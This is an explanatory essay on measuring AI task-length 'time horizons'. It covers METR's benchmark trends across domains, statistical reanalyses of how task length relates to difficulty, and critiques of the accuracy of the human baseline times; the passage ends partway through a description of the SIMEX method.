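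### Similar growth at very different levels

The software, science and mathematics benchmarks gave similar results. On these, leading AI models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. On practice versions of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the doubling time was about three months. METR's original suite was near the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months since 2024.

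The human times behind these figures are often rough, so the agreement between benchmarks is more persuasive than any one figure. For MATH, another set of contest problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on memories of preparing for job interviews.

Computer use was far behind. In OSWorld, an AI model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, and in WebArena it carries out errands on websites. Horizons on these two benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the software and reasoning group but growing at a similar rate. METR put the lag at about two years. That is consistent with a doubling time of four months, at which a 50-fold increase (5.6 doublings) takes 23 months.

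One possible reason for the lag is that AI models struggle to click in the right place. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the AI model had planned the right steps. But this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where AI models can read a page's underlying structure and don't have to locate items in a screenshot. METR considered its OSWorld estimate very uncertain because it had only overall scores and no second benchmark of the same kind.

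Self-driving is the clearest case of slower growth. The horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software doubled about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year). At that rate, a horizon grows 3.5-fold in three years, compared with 512-fold if it doubles every four months.

METR calculated this horizon differently, using the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over from the software. It converted that distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the software fails at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, its chance of driving *t* minutes without a failure is $e^{-t/k}$. The 50% horizon is then *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. An error in the assumed speeds would change every version's horizon by roughly the same factor, so it would have little effect on the doubling time.

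Drivers' behaviour could be a larger source of error. The data come from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners, who may turn the software on only where they expect it to work well. If they trust newer versions on harder roads, the measured growth is slower than the real growth. Tesla is also a poor proxy for self-driving as a whole. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the figures needed for a comparison.

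Since July 2025, software horizons have grown from under two hours to many hours. On TH1.1, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for AI models from 2024 on. The figures above for computer use, driving and video are for AI models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so comparing them with the newest software horizons doesn't show how far behind those domains are today.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

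A more recent estimate comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In AISI's tasks, an AI model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. The human times come from experts' timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest. AISI reports 80% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

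In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Such a large revision within three months shows that a trend fitted to a few AI models can't support strong conclusions. The February estimate does change fairly little when any single model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data for the same period, again at 80% success, and got 4.2 months.

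Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the February trend predicted. By then AISI's suite, like TH1.1, had too few long tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

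AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the models comparable, but it probably also makes the estimated doubling time too long. In separate tests, AISI found that recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the current one lowers their horizons more than those of older models.

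### Messy work and work that needs judgement

A program can quickly and cheaply check answers to cybersecurity exercises, mathematics contests and programming problems, which also makes these tasks easy to train AI on. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, but could not say whether the difference affects only the level of the time horizons or also their growth. It also noted that its benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

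Kwa and colleagues examined part of this problem in the original study by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the environment changes during the task and whether a mistake is irreversible. AI models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. But performance improved at similar rates in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon but has little effect on the trend.

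However, the evidence covers only a narrow range of messiness, and even the messier half of the tasks were less messy than the work in most jobs. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness factors and none had more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues tested AI models on tasks that call for judgement. In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer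 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Those two statements are difficult to reconcile. The grades are the better guide because they are in METR's own words and show the direction of change. They don't show the rate, because nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

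Companies that build AI have begun to publish evidence of how well AI models do the work their employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed example. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on this work than on METR's original suite. Results also vary a lot within the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that AI agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If both kinds of task took people equally long, this gap would mean a 16-fold difference in horizon at METR's usual slope.

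Naam (2026) uses such data to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend misleads people about real work. At 80% success, METR-style horizons for the same AI models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as those Google has published for its own work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

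The difference in level is too large to dismiss, even though Naam's METR-style horizons are converted from an index that pools many benchmarks, not measured on METR's tasks. The claim about growth is weaker because a horizon with a four-month doubling time doubles only once between June and October, and a change in the kind of work employees hand over could hide that doubling. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that the rate of progress may also differ between messy work and benchmarks, and a longer series would be valuable.

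### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

On Video-MME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. That is a slope of roughly 0.15, well below METR's minimum slope. Extending the curve, METR estimated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. That horizon would be meaningless, because the model gets nearly a fifth of the questions wrong even for videos under two minutes.

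Long videos may contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR used CG-Bench, whose annotations mark the parts of each video that a person needs to see to answer the question. GPT-4o mini's success rate on 3,000 questions fell by only 0.9 percentage points each time the relevant footage doubled in length, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long they need to answer, and the actual time people take might predict difficulty better.

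On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success also had no significant relationship with the fee the client paid. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble the software tasks on which human completion time predicts AI success well.

A domain can also stop being measurable as scores near the maximum, because the remaining failures have little to do with how long a question takes experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that take experts longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly did. METR left out the points where success fell too little with length.

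The largest study of ordinary work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), also found a very low slope. Its tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The study kept those with a substantial written component for which GPT-4 predicted that AI could save at least 10% of the time. This gave 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and five of 41 AI models attempted each example. People with experience of the job judged how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager would accept it without edits. They gave over 60,000 ratings.

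Across all AI models, 60% of answers were good enough to use as they were. Longer tasks had lower success rates, but the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time a human needs, or 0.08 per doubling. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the data of Kwa and colleagues, the log-odds fell by 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as much.

When the curve is flat, a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot. With a slope of 0.6, an AI model's 50% horizon doubles when its success rate on tasks at the original horizon length rises from 50% to 65%. With a slope of 0.08, a rise from 50% to 52% is enough. If people rated the answers slightly more generously, that would have the same effect.

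This explains why Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AI models can do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's software trend. In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models succeeded on 60% of tasks that take people 90 minutes. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, the length they could manage at 60% success would have grown to about 70 hours by the third quarter of 2025. The same improvement, measured on the 90-minute tasks, was a rise in success rate from about 60% to just over 70% over those 15 months.

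If the curve had been four times as steep, the same gain in log-odds would have given a doubling time of almost 11 months. So the 2.7-month doubling time is not evidence that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks of all lengths.

The reason the curve is so flat is less clear. Mertens and colleagues tested whether METR's very short tasks explained the difference, but without them the slope on METR's data was still 0.99 per tenfold increase. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Fitting each AI model separately did not explain the gap either. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the work is more varied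 than METR's and often has no single right answer.

The survey's format may partly explain the flat curve. Each task had to fit into one self-contained prompt, and the AI models had to answer in at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper, and 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway. But a job that takes a person several days usually involves finding information, working with files and consulting other people. A self-contained prompt removes much of that work, and probably removes more of it from a week-long job than from a ten-minute one. If so, the same jobs done in an office would show a steeper curve.

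The slope also varied between occupations. In computing and mathematical jobs it was 0.29 per tenfold increase, and in architecture and engineering it was 0.34. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero in healthcare, legal work and about half of the other groups. Even the steepest slope, 0.39 in personal care and service, is about 0.12 per doubling, which is half of METR's minimum, so none of these groups should have a time horizon under METR's rule.

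## Is a task that takes people longer harder for AI in the same proportion?

AI models do clearly worse on METR's longer tasks, whereas length made little difference in the office work that Mertens and colleagues studied. But METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so going from three minutes to six minutes adds as much difficulty as going from three hours to six hours. If this is wrong for some range of task lengths, doubling the time horizon in that range represents more or less progress than doubling it elsewhere.

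An online essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, objects that time is a poor guide to difficulty in general. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. METR, however, only needs time to track difficulty statistically among software tasks of up to 30 hours, and its own data can show whether it does.

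*BRIDGE* (2026) reported a straight-line relation between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI across several benchmarks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an IRT model to METR's data. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption of a straight line and estimated the relation's shape from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

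### A curve that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian took as their baseline the version of METR's formula in which all AI models share one slope. They then replaced its difficulty term, the slope times the logarithm of human time, with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the ability of AI model *j*, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The baseline uses a straight line for *f*, while the new version uses a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall, so longer tasks can't come out as easier on average. An AI model's 50% horizon is the human time at which difficulty equals the model's ability.

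All 26 AI models share the same spline. In March, METR (2026) had instead fitted a separate spline to each AI model. In that test, the straight line with a shared slope made the best predictions, and the separate splines were not among the methods that came close. One AI model's results provide too little data to estimate the shape of a curve well, so the spline fits a lot of noise. If many AI models share a bend, pooling their results makes it much easier to see.

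### Equal length, unequal difficulty

The shared spline still treats any two ten-minute tasks as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian's other statistical model, an explanatory IRT model, gives each task its own latent difficulty *θ*:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + u_{\text{family}} + e_i$$

The model is called explanatory because it uses how long a task takes people and which family it belongs to to explain part of its difficulty. The term *u* makes a whole family of tasks harder or easier than their length suggests, and *e* does the same for a single task. If nearly all AI models fail one particular ten-minute task, the fit can raise that task's estimated difficulty instead of lowering every AI model's estimated ability. The family term also serves the same purpose as METR's rule of thumb for weighting tasks by the size of their family.

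Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a success curve has to average over easy and hard ones. Suppose an AI model's ability is one unit above the average difficulty of ten-minute tasks. If all ten-minute tasks were equally hard, it would pass 73% of them. If half were two units harder than average and half two units easier, it would pass 27% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, or 61% overall. Estimating the model's ability from that 61% as if the tasks were equally hard would make it look weaker than it is.

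The IRT model also allows for the fact that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If an AI model had a 50% chance of success on each of six independent attempts, all six would agree only 3% of the time. Even with a 95% chance, they would agree only about 74% of the time. The baseline, which assumes that attempts are independent, predicts that about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data should be unanimous, but 83% were. On many two-hour tasks, for example, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt.

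Some of the excess arises because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which the *u* and *e* terms cover. The rest is specific to each pair of AI model and task. The model either can or can't use a trick that the task requires, and trying again doesn't help much. Six attempts therefore provide less information than six independent ones would. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, they provide as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent attempts, so the IRT model gives repeated attempts less weight.

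### Nearly flat from two minutes to half an hour

In both statistical models, difficulty for AI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A half-hour task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI than a three-minute one.

Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's chart. The table uses invented slopes to show how large the difference could be. Each doubling of human time adds 0.15 to a task's difficulty in the flat region and 0.6 above it.

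| AI model's horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 38% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 62% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 92% | 88% | 50% |

The AI models in the first two rows are fairly similar, with a modest improvement from one to the other and almost none on five-hour tasks. The third model is much more capable than either.

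It isn't clear why this region is flat. SWAA tasks are shorter and RE-Bench tasks longer, so every task in this range must come from HCAST. A three-minute HCAST task may require an AI model to navigate files and run commands, much as a half-hour task does, and that could be the hard part for a weaker model. In that case, the flat region would be specific to the tasks METR collected. If tasks are spread evenly along the scale, the region holds only about 60 of them, from even fewer families. A new set of tasks between two and 30 minutes long, written by other people, would be a good test of whether the flat region appears more generally.

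### Predictions for unseen tasks

A curve that can bend will always fit the existing data at least as well as a straight line, so a better fit is weak evidence for the curve. Nguyen and Fithian therefore tested their statistical models on tasks not used in the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four of them, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. They kept families together because related tasks are so alike that including one crossword in the fitting data would make the result on another easy to predict.

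They graded the predictions in four ways. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted chance and the result, so a prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the AI model passes and 0.49 if it fails. The log score gives confident mistakes a larger penalty. The other two scores evaluate the horizons, one at 50% and one at 80%. A failure on a task shorter than the AI model's 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a pass on a longer task adds 0.2. The expected penalties are equal where the true chance of success is 80%, so a horizon that is too long or too short has a higher expected penalty overall.

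Nguyen and Fithian combined each of these scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 measures. Both of their statistical models did better than the shared-slope baseline on all 12. That baseline was fairly strong, since it had already done better than METR's standard version. But the 12 results are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be, because all the measures are calculated from the same predictions on the same tasks.

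A large part of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The straight line cuts through the flat region instead of following it, so it misjudges these models the most. Nguyen and Fithian single out six of these models whose horizons changed substantially. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. In its March analysis, METR listed giving each task its own difficulty among the more complex options it had yet to explore properly, and thought such options were relatively unlikely to move the results outside the intervals.

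The straight line, the spline and the IRT model give almost the same success curves for the strongest AI models. The curves for the weakest models differ mainly in the tail. The newest models' horizons, which attract the most attention, therefore depend very little on whether the relationship between task length and difficulty is straight or curved.

The evidence about any single AI model is much weaker than the evidence for the group. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated the improvement in prediction for each of the 26 models, and most of the 95% intervals include zero. The results are a good reason to believe that difficulty does not follow a straight line across this suite, but they do not justify treating a new figure for a particular model as a settled replacement for METR's.

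### What a horizon needs in order to measure ability

Nguyen and Fithian describe time horizons as one case of a general method they call capability anchoring. Researchers estimate test-takers' abilities and tasks' difficulties from passes and failures, work out how difficulty depends on some outside measurement, and then express each ability in the units of that measurement. The Lexile framework, a well-known example from school testing, predicts how hard a text is from its sentence length and word frequency, and expresses a child's reading ability as the difficulty of the texts the child can follow. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measurement for robots.

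They propose five questions for judging whether an anchored measure like this is valid:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people want to know about?
2. Do one number for each AI model's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well, or would more numbers do much better?
3. Does the outside measurement (here, human time) have the same objective meaning for every task, does that meaning capture what people want to know, and is the measurement accurate?
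4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI? They call this predictiveness.
5. Is the relation between human time and difficulty the same all along the scale? They call this comparability.

Most published criticism of time horizons concerns the choice of tasks, the use of a single scale, or the meaning and accuracy of the human times. Nguyen and Fithian assume that all of these are sound, and test only whether horizons are predictive and comparable. Their results can therefore show that a horizon is misleading, but not that it is valid. The much shorter horizons for computer use give some reason to doubt that a single ability is enough to describe AI performance outside software.

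Human time fails to predict difficulty for AI if a model with a much longer horizon than another hardly does better on tasks whose lengths fall between the two horizons. This was true across the full range of task lengths for METR's video questions and for the office tasks of Mertens and colleagues. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian judge this by plotting each task's latent difficulty against its human time and fitting a curve. Human time is a useful guide where the curve is at least as steep as a reference line. The line has the slope at which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty.

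Equal ratios of human time can stand for unequal gains in AI ability, even when human time is a good predictor of difficulty on average. Nguyen and Fithian believe they are the first to discuss this problem for time horizons. Their second chart has a line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing the predicted success of AI models by release date. If the lines are evenly spread, equal ratios of human time mean roughly equal differences in difficulty. In METR's data, the lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so AI models reach 50% on the 15-minute tasks soon after they reach it on the four-minute ones.

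A chart of the straight-line baseline can't reveal such a problem, because the baseline's formula spaces the lines evenly whatever the data look like.

### The same trend without the hours

The abilities in these statistical models can also be charted without converting them into human time. Nguyen and Fithian did this for leading AI models, using abilities from their IRT model. Because ability has no natural unit or zero, they first stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996, so the rescaled abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. They are visibly closer to METR's horizons than the IRT model's own horizons are.

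An R² this high is still compatible with some differences, because the horizons cover a wide range. If their logarithms have a standard deviation of four doublings, the typical discrepancy is about a quarter of a doubling, or 19%, which is small compared with METR's intervals for single AI models.

The match follows from how METR estimates a horizon. Every task that an AI model attempts affects the fitted curve, and a straight line works well for most of them because they lie outside the flat region. So the fit gets the model's overall ability about right. The error arises when METR uses a straight line to convert that ability into minutes, because the true conversion is curved. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the match would have disappeared if the true conversion had curved more sharply.

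They suggest that METR's method may be measuring ability but labelling the result in hours. If so, the height of a point on the chart is a sound measure of an AI model's ability on these tasks, even where the figure in hours is wrong. They don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

A straight line on METR's chart then means that the log-odds of success on any given task rise at a constant rate, a description that doesn't depend on human time. At a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds. With a doubling time of 131 days, the log-odds rise by 1.67 in a year, which multiplies the odds of success by about 5.3. If leading AI models complete a task 10% of the time, the leading models a year later would complete it 37% of the time.

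The bend alone is not a good explanation for the recent acceleration. METR's trend lines from 2023 and from 2024 are both steeper than the line from 2019, and both start with AI models whose horizons are in the flat region, where longer tasks are hardly harder. Crossing that region could make horizons grow faster than abilities. But the abilities, which are not converted into minutes after the fit, follow METR's points very closely, so any clear steepening in those points should appear in the abilities too.

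The bend matters more to anyone who takes the hours literally. Suppose the slopes are those in the earlier table, the flat region runs from two to 32 minutes, and the ability of leading AI models rises by 0.6 every four months. Their true horizon goes from one minute to two, jumps to 32, then goes to 64, 128 and 256. The doubling time is two months between the two-minute and 128-minute models, but four months between the 32-minute and 256-minute models. Ability grew at the same rate throughout, so the doubling time of a literal horizon would depend on whether the chosen period includes the jump.

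Plotting ability avoids this but makes the chart harder to understand, because few people have as good a feel for log-odds as they do for hours of work. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about exponential progress need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth. According to Lewis, no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Rasch abilities come closer than hours do, since a unit always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but only if the statistical model is right and only for tasks like those in the suite. Even then, equal gains in log-odds on METR's tasks may not be equally useful to an employer, or equally dangerous.

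### Beyond 30 hours

The relation between human time and difficulty is unknown beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays roughly linear for longer tasks. The curve could flatten again or become unusually steep.

This could change the doubling time a lot. The table shows how long leading AI models would take to go from a 30-hour horizon to a 120-hour horizon, or two doublings, if their ability kept rising by 0.6 every 131 days. The three slopes are again invented.

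| Difficulty added per doubling of human time | Gain in ability needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (nearly flat) | 0.3 | 66 days |
| 0.6 (as before) | 1.2 | 262 days |
| 1.2 (steep) | 2.4 | 524 days |

Cotra argues that long projects may be bundles of shorter jobs, which is a reason to expect difficulty for AI to rise little over some range of task lengths. Difficulty could also rise steeply over some range, for example if small mistakes build up over weeks until the project fails.

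Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the suite past 30 hours. Six weeks after their paper, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on TH2, which has much longer tasks. They reported a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, which is in the range where TH1.1 gives no information about the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian's charts could show whether TH2 also has flat or steep stretches, provided that the human times, most of them estimates, are accurate enough to place each task correctly on the scale.

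## How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR's human times are rough, particularly for the longest tasks. In TH1.1, about four people typically attempted each task, and its human time is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR used estimates for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

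Errors in the human times can change the doubling time only if the percentage error differs between short and long tasks, so it matters where the errors come from and whether they grow or shrink with task length.

### How METR times a task

Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the AI models, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues found that this set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would make up most of the measured time on a two-second task. For the very short SWAA tasks, METR's own employees therefore did the timing in a purpose-built web app.

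When no baseliner had completed a task, METR's researchers estimated its length from informal test runs and from the times for similar tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that no baseliner finished the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both would earn more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but dislikes the incentive, and points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

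The baselines for hard tasks may have the opposite problem, because METR mostly stopped attempts at around eight hours. Suppose one task takes people between one and 10 hours, and another takes between one and 100. If only attempts under eight hours count, both tasks get about the same human time.

Long tasks with baselines may therefore look too short, and those with estimates too long. Estimates are more common for the hardest tasks, so together these errors could exaggerate the differences in task length and make progress look too fast. When the contributor refitted the original trend without the estimated tasks, almost nothing changed. One likely reason is that the AI models of early 2025 failed most of these tasks, so their exact lengths hardly affected the success curves. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the suite's longest software tasks at least some of the time, so the same check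 would be a much harder test now.

### Who the baseliners are and what they are paid

Nathan Witkin made the most sweeping criticism of the human times in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026). METR recruited the 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin counts around three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people. He argues that such a small and unusual sample can't show how long tasks take software engineers in general, let alone humans in general. The baseliners also knew little about the tasks in advance, and some worked outside their speciality.

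METR did not comment before the essay appeared, but Thomas Kwa discussed several of the same points in METR's (2026) note on the method's limits, published that month. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and that different conventions for the human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the times by about 25%. Kwa considers consistency most important.

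It is also unclear whether the baseliners were too slow overall. Kwa and colleagues say that baseliners lack the background knowledge an employee has, which makes them slower, but are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes them faster. Witkin's essay deals mostly with the first effect.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour for the tasks it was timing. They earned $50 to $100 an hour and could get two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate multiplied by that average. At $75 an hour, with an average of four hours, the success bonus is $150 and the speed bonus is $300. Working an hour longer than necessary earns another $75, so it raises expected pay unless it lowers the chance of winning the speed bonus by more than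 25 percentage points.

Witkin has a point about a single task. But a baseliner with more tasks to choose from can earn the same $75 by finishing and starting another, with a new chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues thought the scheme encouraged people to hurry, guessing or giving up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Without an experiment that varies the pay, nobody can say which effect was stronger.

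Readers of an earlier version of the essay had repeatedly objected that a constant error would not change the trend, and Witkin answers that the errors are probably not constant. In the comments on the essay at Transformer, a reader argued that the graph must contain some information. Witkin replied that it should not change anyone's mind at all. The graph may show that AI is improving at software engineering, but in Witkin's view it is too noisy to show how fast. Two reanalyses later in 2026 quantified that noise.

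### Counting the people who gave up

Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out of the human times partly because including them properly would have required many more attempts. They also thought many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise.

The people who finish a task tend to be the ones who can do it quickly. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed, so Kwa and colleagues expect the human times for these tasks to be too short. If the times are too short, the newest AI models have longer time horizons, and progress has been faster, than METR reports.

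Survival analysis can use failed attempts as well as successful ones. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients leave before the end. Suppose two people complete a task, after two hours and four hours, and two others give up, after three hours and six hours. METR's method gives 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Survival analysis also uses the two failures, treating three hours and six hours as the minimum times those people would have needed.

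After two hours, one of the four people has finished, which leaves 75% unfinished. Another gives up at three hours, and one of the remaining two finishes at four hours, which halves the unfinished share to 37.5%. That is the first time the share falls below half, so the median time is four hours instead of 2.8. The calculation assumes that people who gave up would have finished at the same rate as everyone else if they had continued. If they gave up because they were stuck, four hours is still an underestimate.

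ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%. This large increase in the horizons has little effect on the trend. Even if the oldest AI model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, that would add only 0.2 doublings to the series. METR measured 7.7 doublings from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, so the doubling time would shorten by less than 3%.

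The failures have a much larger effect when AI models are compared with the baseliners' own success rates. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length up to which an AI model is more reliable than the baseliners. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Much of this difference could arise because the measure is the point where the human and AI success curves cross, and people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. If the slope is 0.6 for AI models and 0.43 for people, the gap between the two curves changes by only 0.17 for each doubling of task length. When an AI model's 50% horizon doubles, its whole curve rises by 0.6, so the crossing point moves by 0.6/0.17, or about 3.5 doublings of task length. That would turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into one of 1.9 months.

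A measure like this depends heavily on how quickly human success falls as tasks get longer, and so on why people gave up. Taken literally, the data imply that METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made that figure artificially low. If they are right, the measure puts the crossing point at too long a task length, and its estimate of how fast that point grows is also unreliable.

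### How much the noise blurs a horizon

In the March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry measured the random error in the human times. When several people had completed the same task, Barry looked at how much their times varied. To measure the error in estimated times, Barry used tasks whose length METR had estimated before anyone completed them, and compared each estimate with the times baseliners later achieved.

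About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error in proportion to the square root of the number of successful attempts, so with four, 80% of human times should be within a factor of about 1.6. Estimates don't benefit from this averaging. If METR's estimates for TH2 are as noisy as those Barry examined, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

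Witkin complains that METR's published intervals leave this error out, and predicts that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous. This is true for a single task. With three successful attempts, Barry's figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.4 times the measured time.

A horizon depends on many tasks, though, and independent errors largely cancel out. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, including that from having few attempts and from using estimates, the intervals for the horizons became only 14% wider. If errors in the human times are independent of the errors METR's intervals already cover, the squares of the interval widths add. Errors in the human times alone would then give an interval a little over half as wide as METR's current ones.

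Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so a systematic error changed ErnestScribbler's horizons by a factor of 2.3. Witkin worries about a similar error because METR recruits everyone from one social network. Such an error would make any statement about what "humans" can do in five hours unreliable, but it changed the doubling times by less than 10%. That is strong evidence against Witkin's recommendation to ignore the trend, although it covers only the errors that ErnestScribbler could test.

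### Why the longest tasks are probably too long

Random errors also mean that the longest estimates in a task suite will mostly be too high. Suppose ten tasks each take people eight hours, and METR estimates their lengths separately. Some estimates will come out at four hours and some at 16. An AI model that completes the tasks estimated at 16 hours gets credit for 16-hour work when it has done eight-hour work.

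To see how much this matters, Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but anyone can add more and watch what happens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how large the existing errors are. Barry used the spread between people for tasks with baselines and the larger spread for estimates.
2. Multiply each human time by a random factor to add further noise of the same kind, and refit the success curves. Barry did this 200 times for each amount of added noise.
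3. Find how the average horizon changes as the noise increases.
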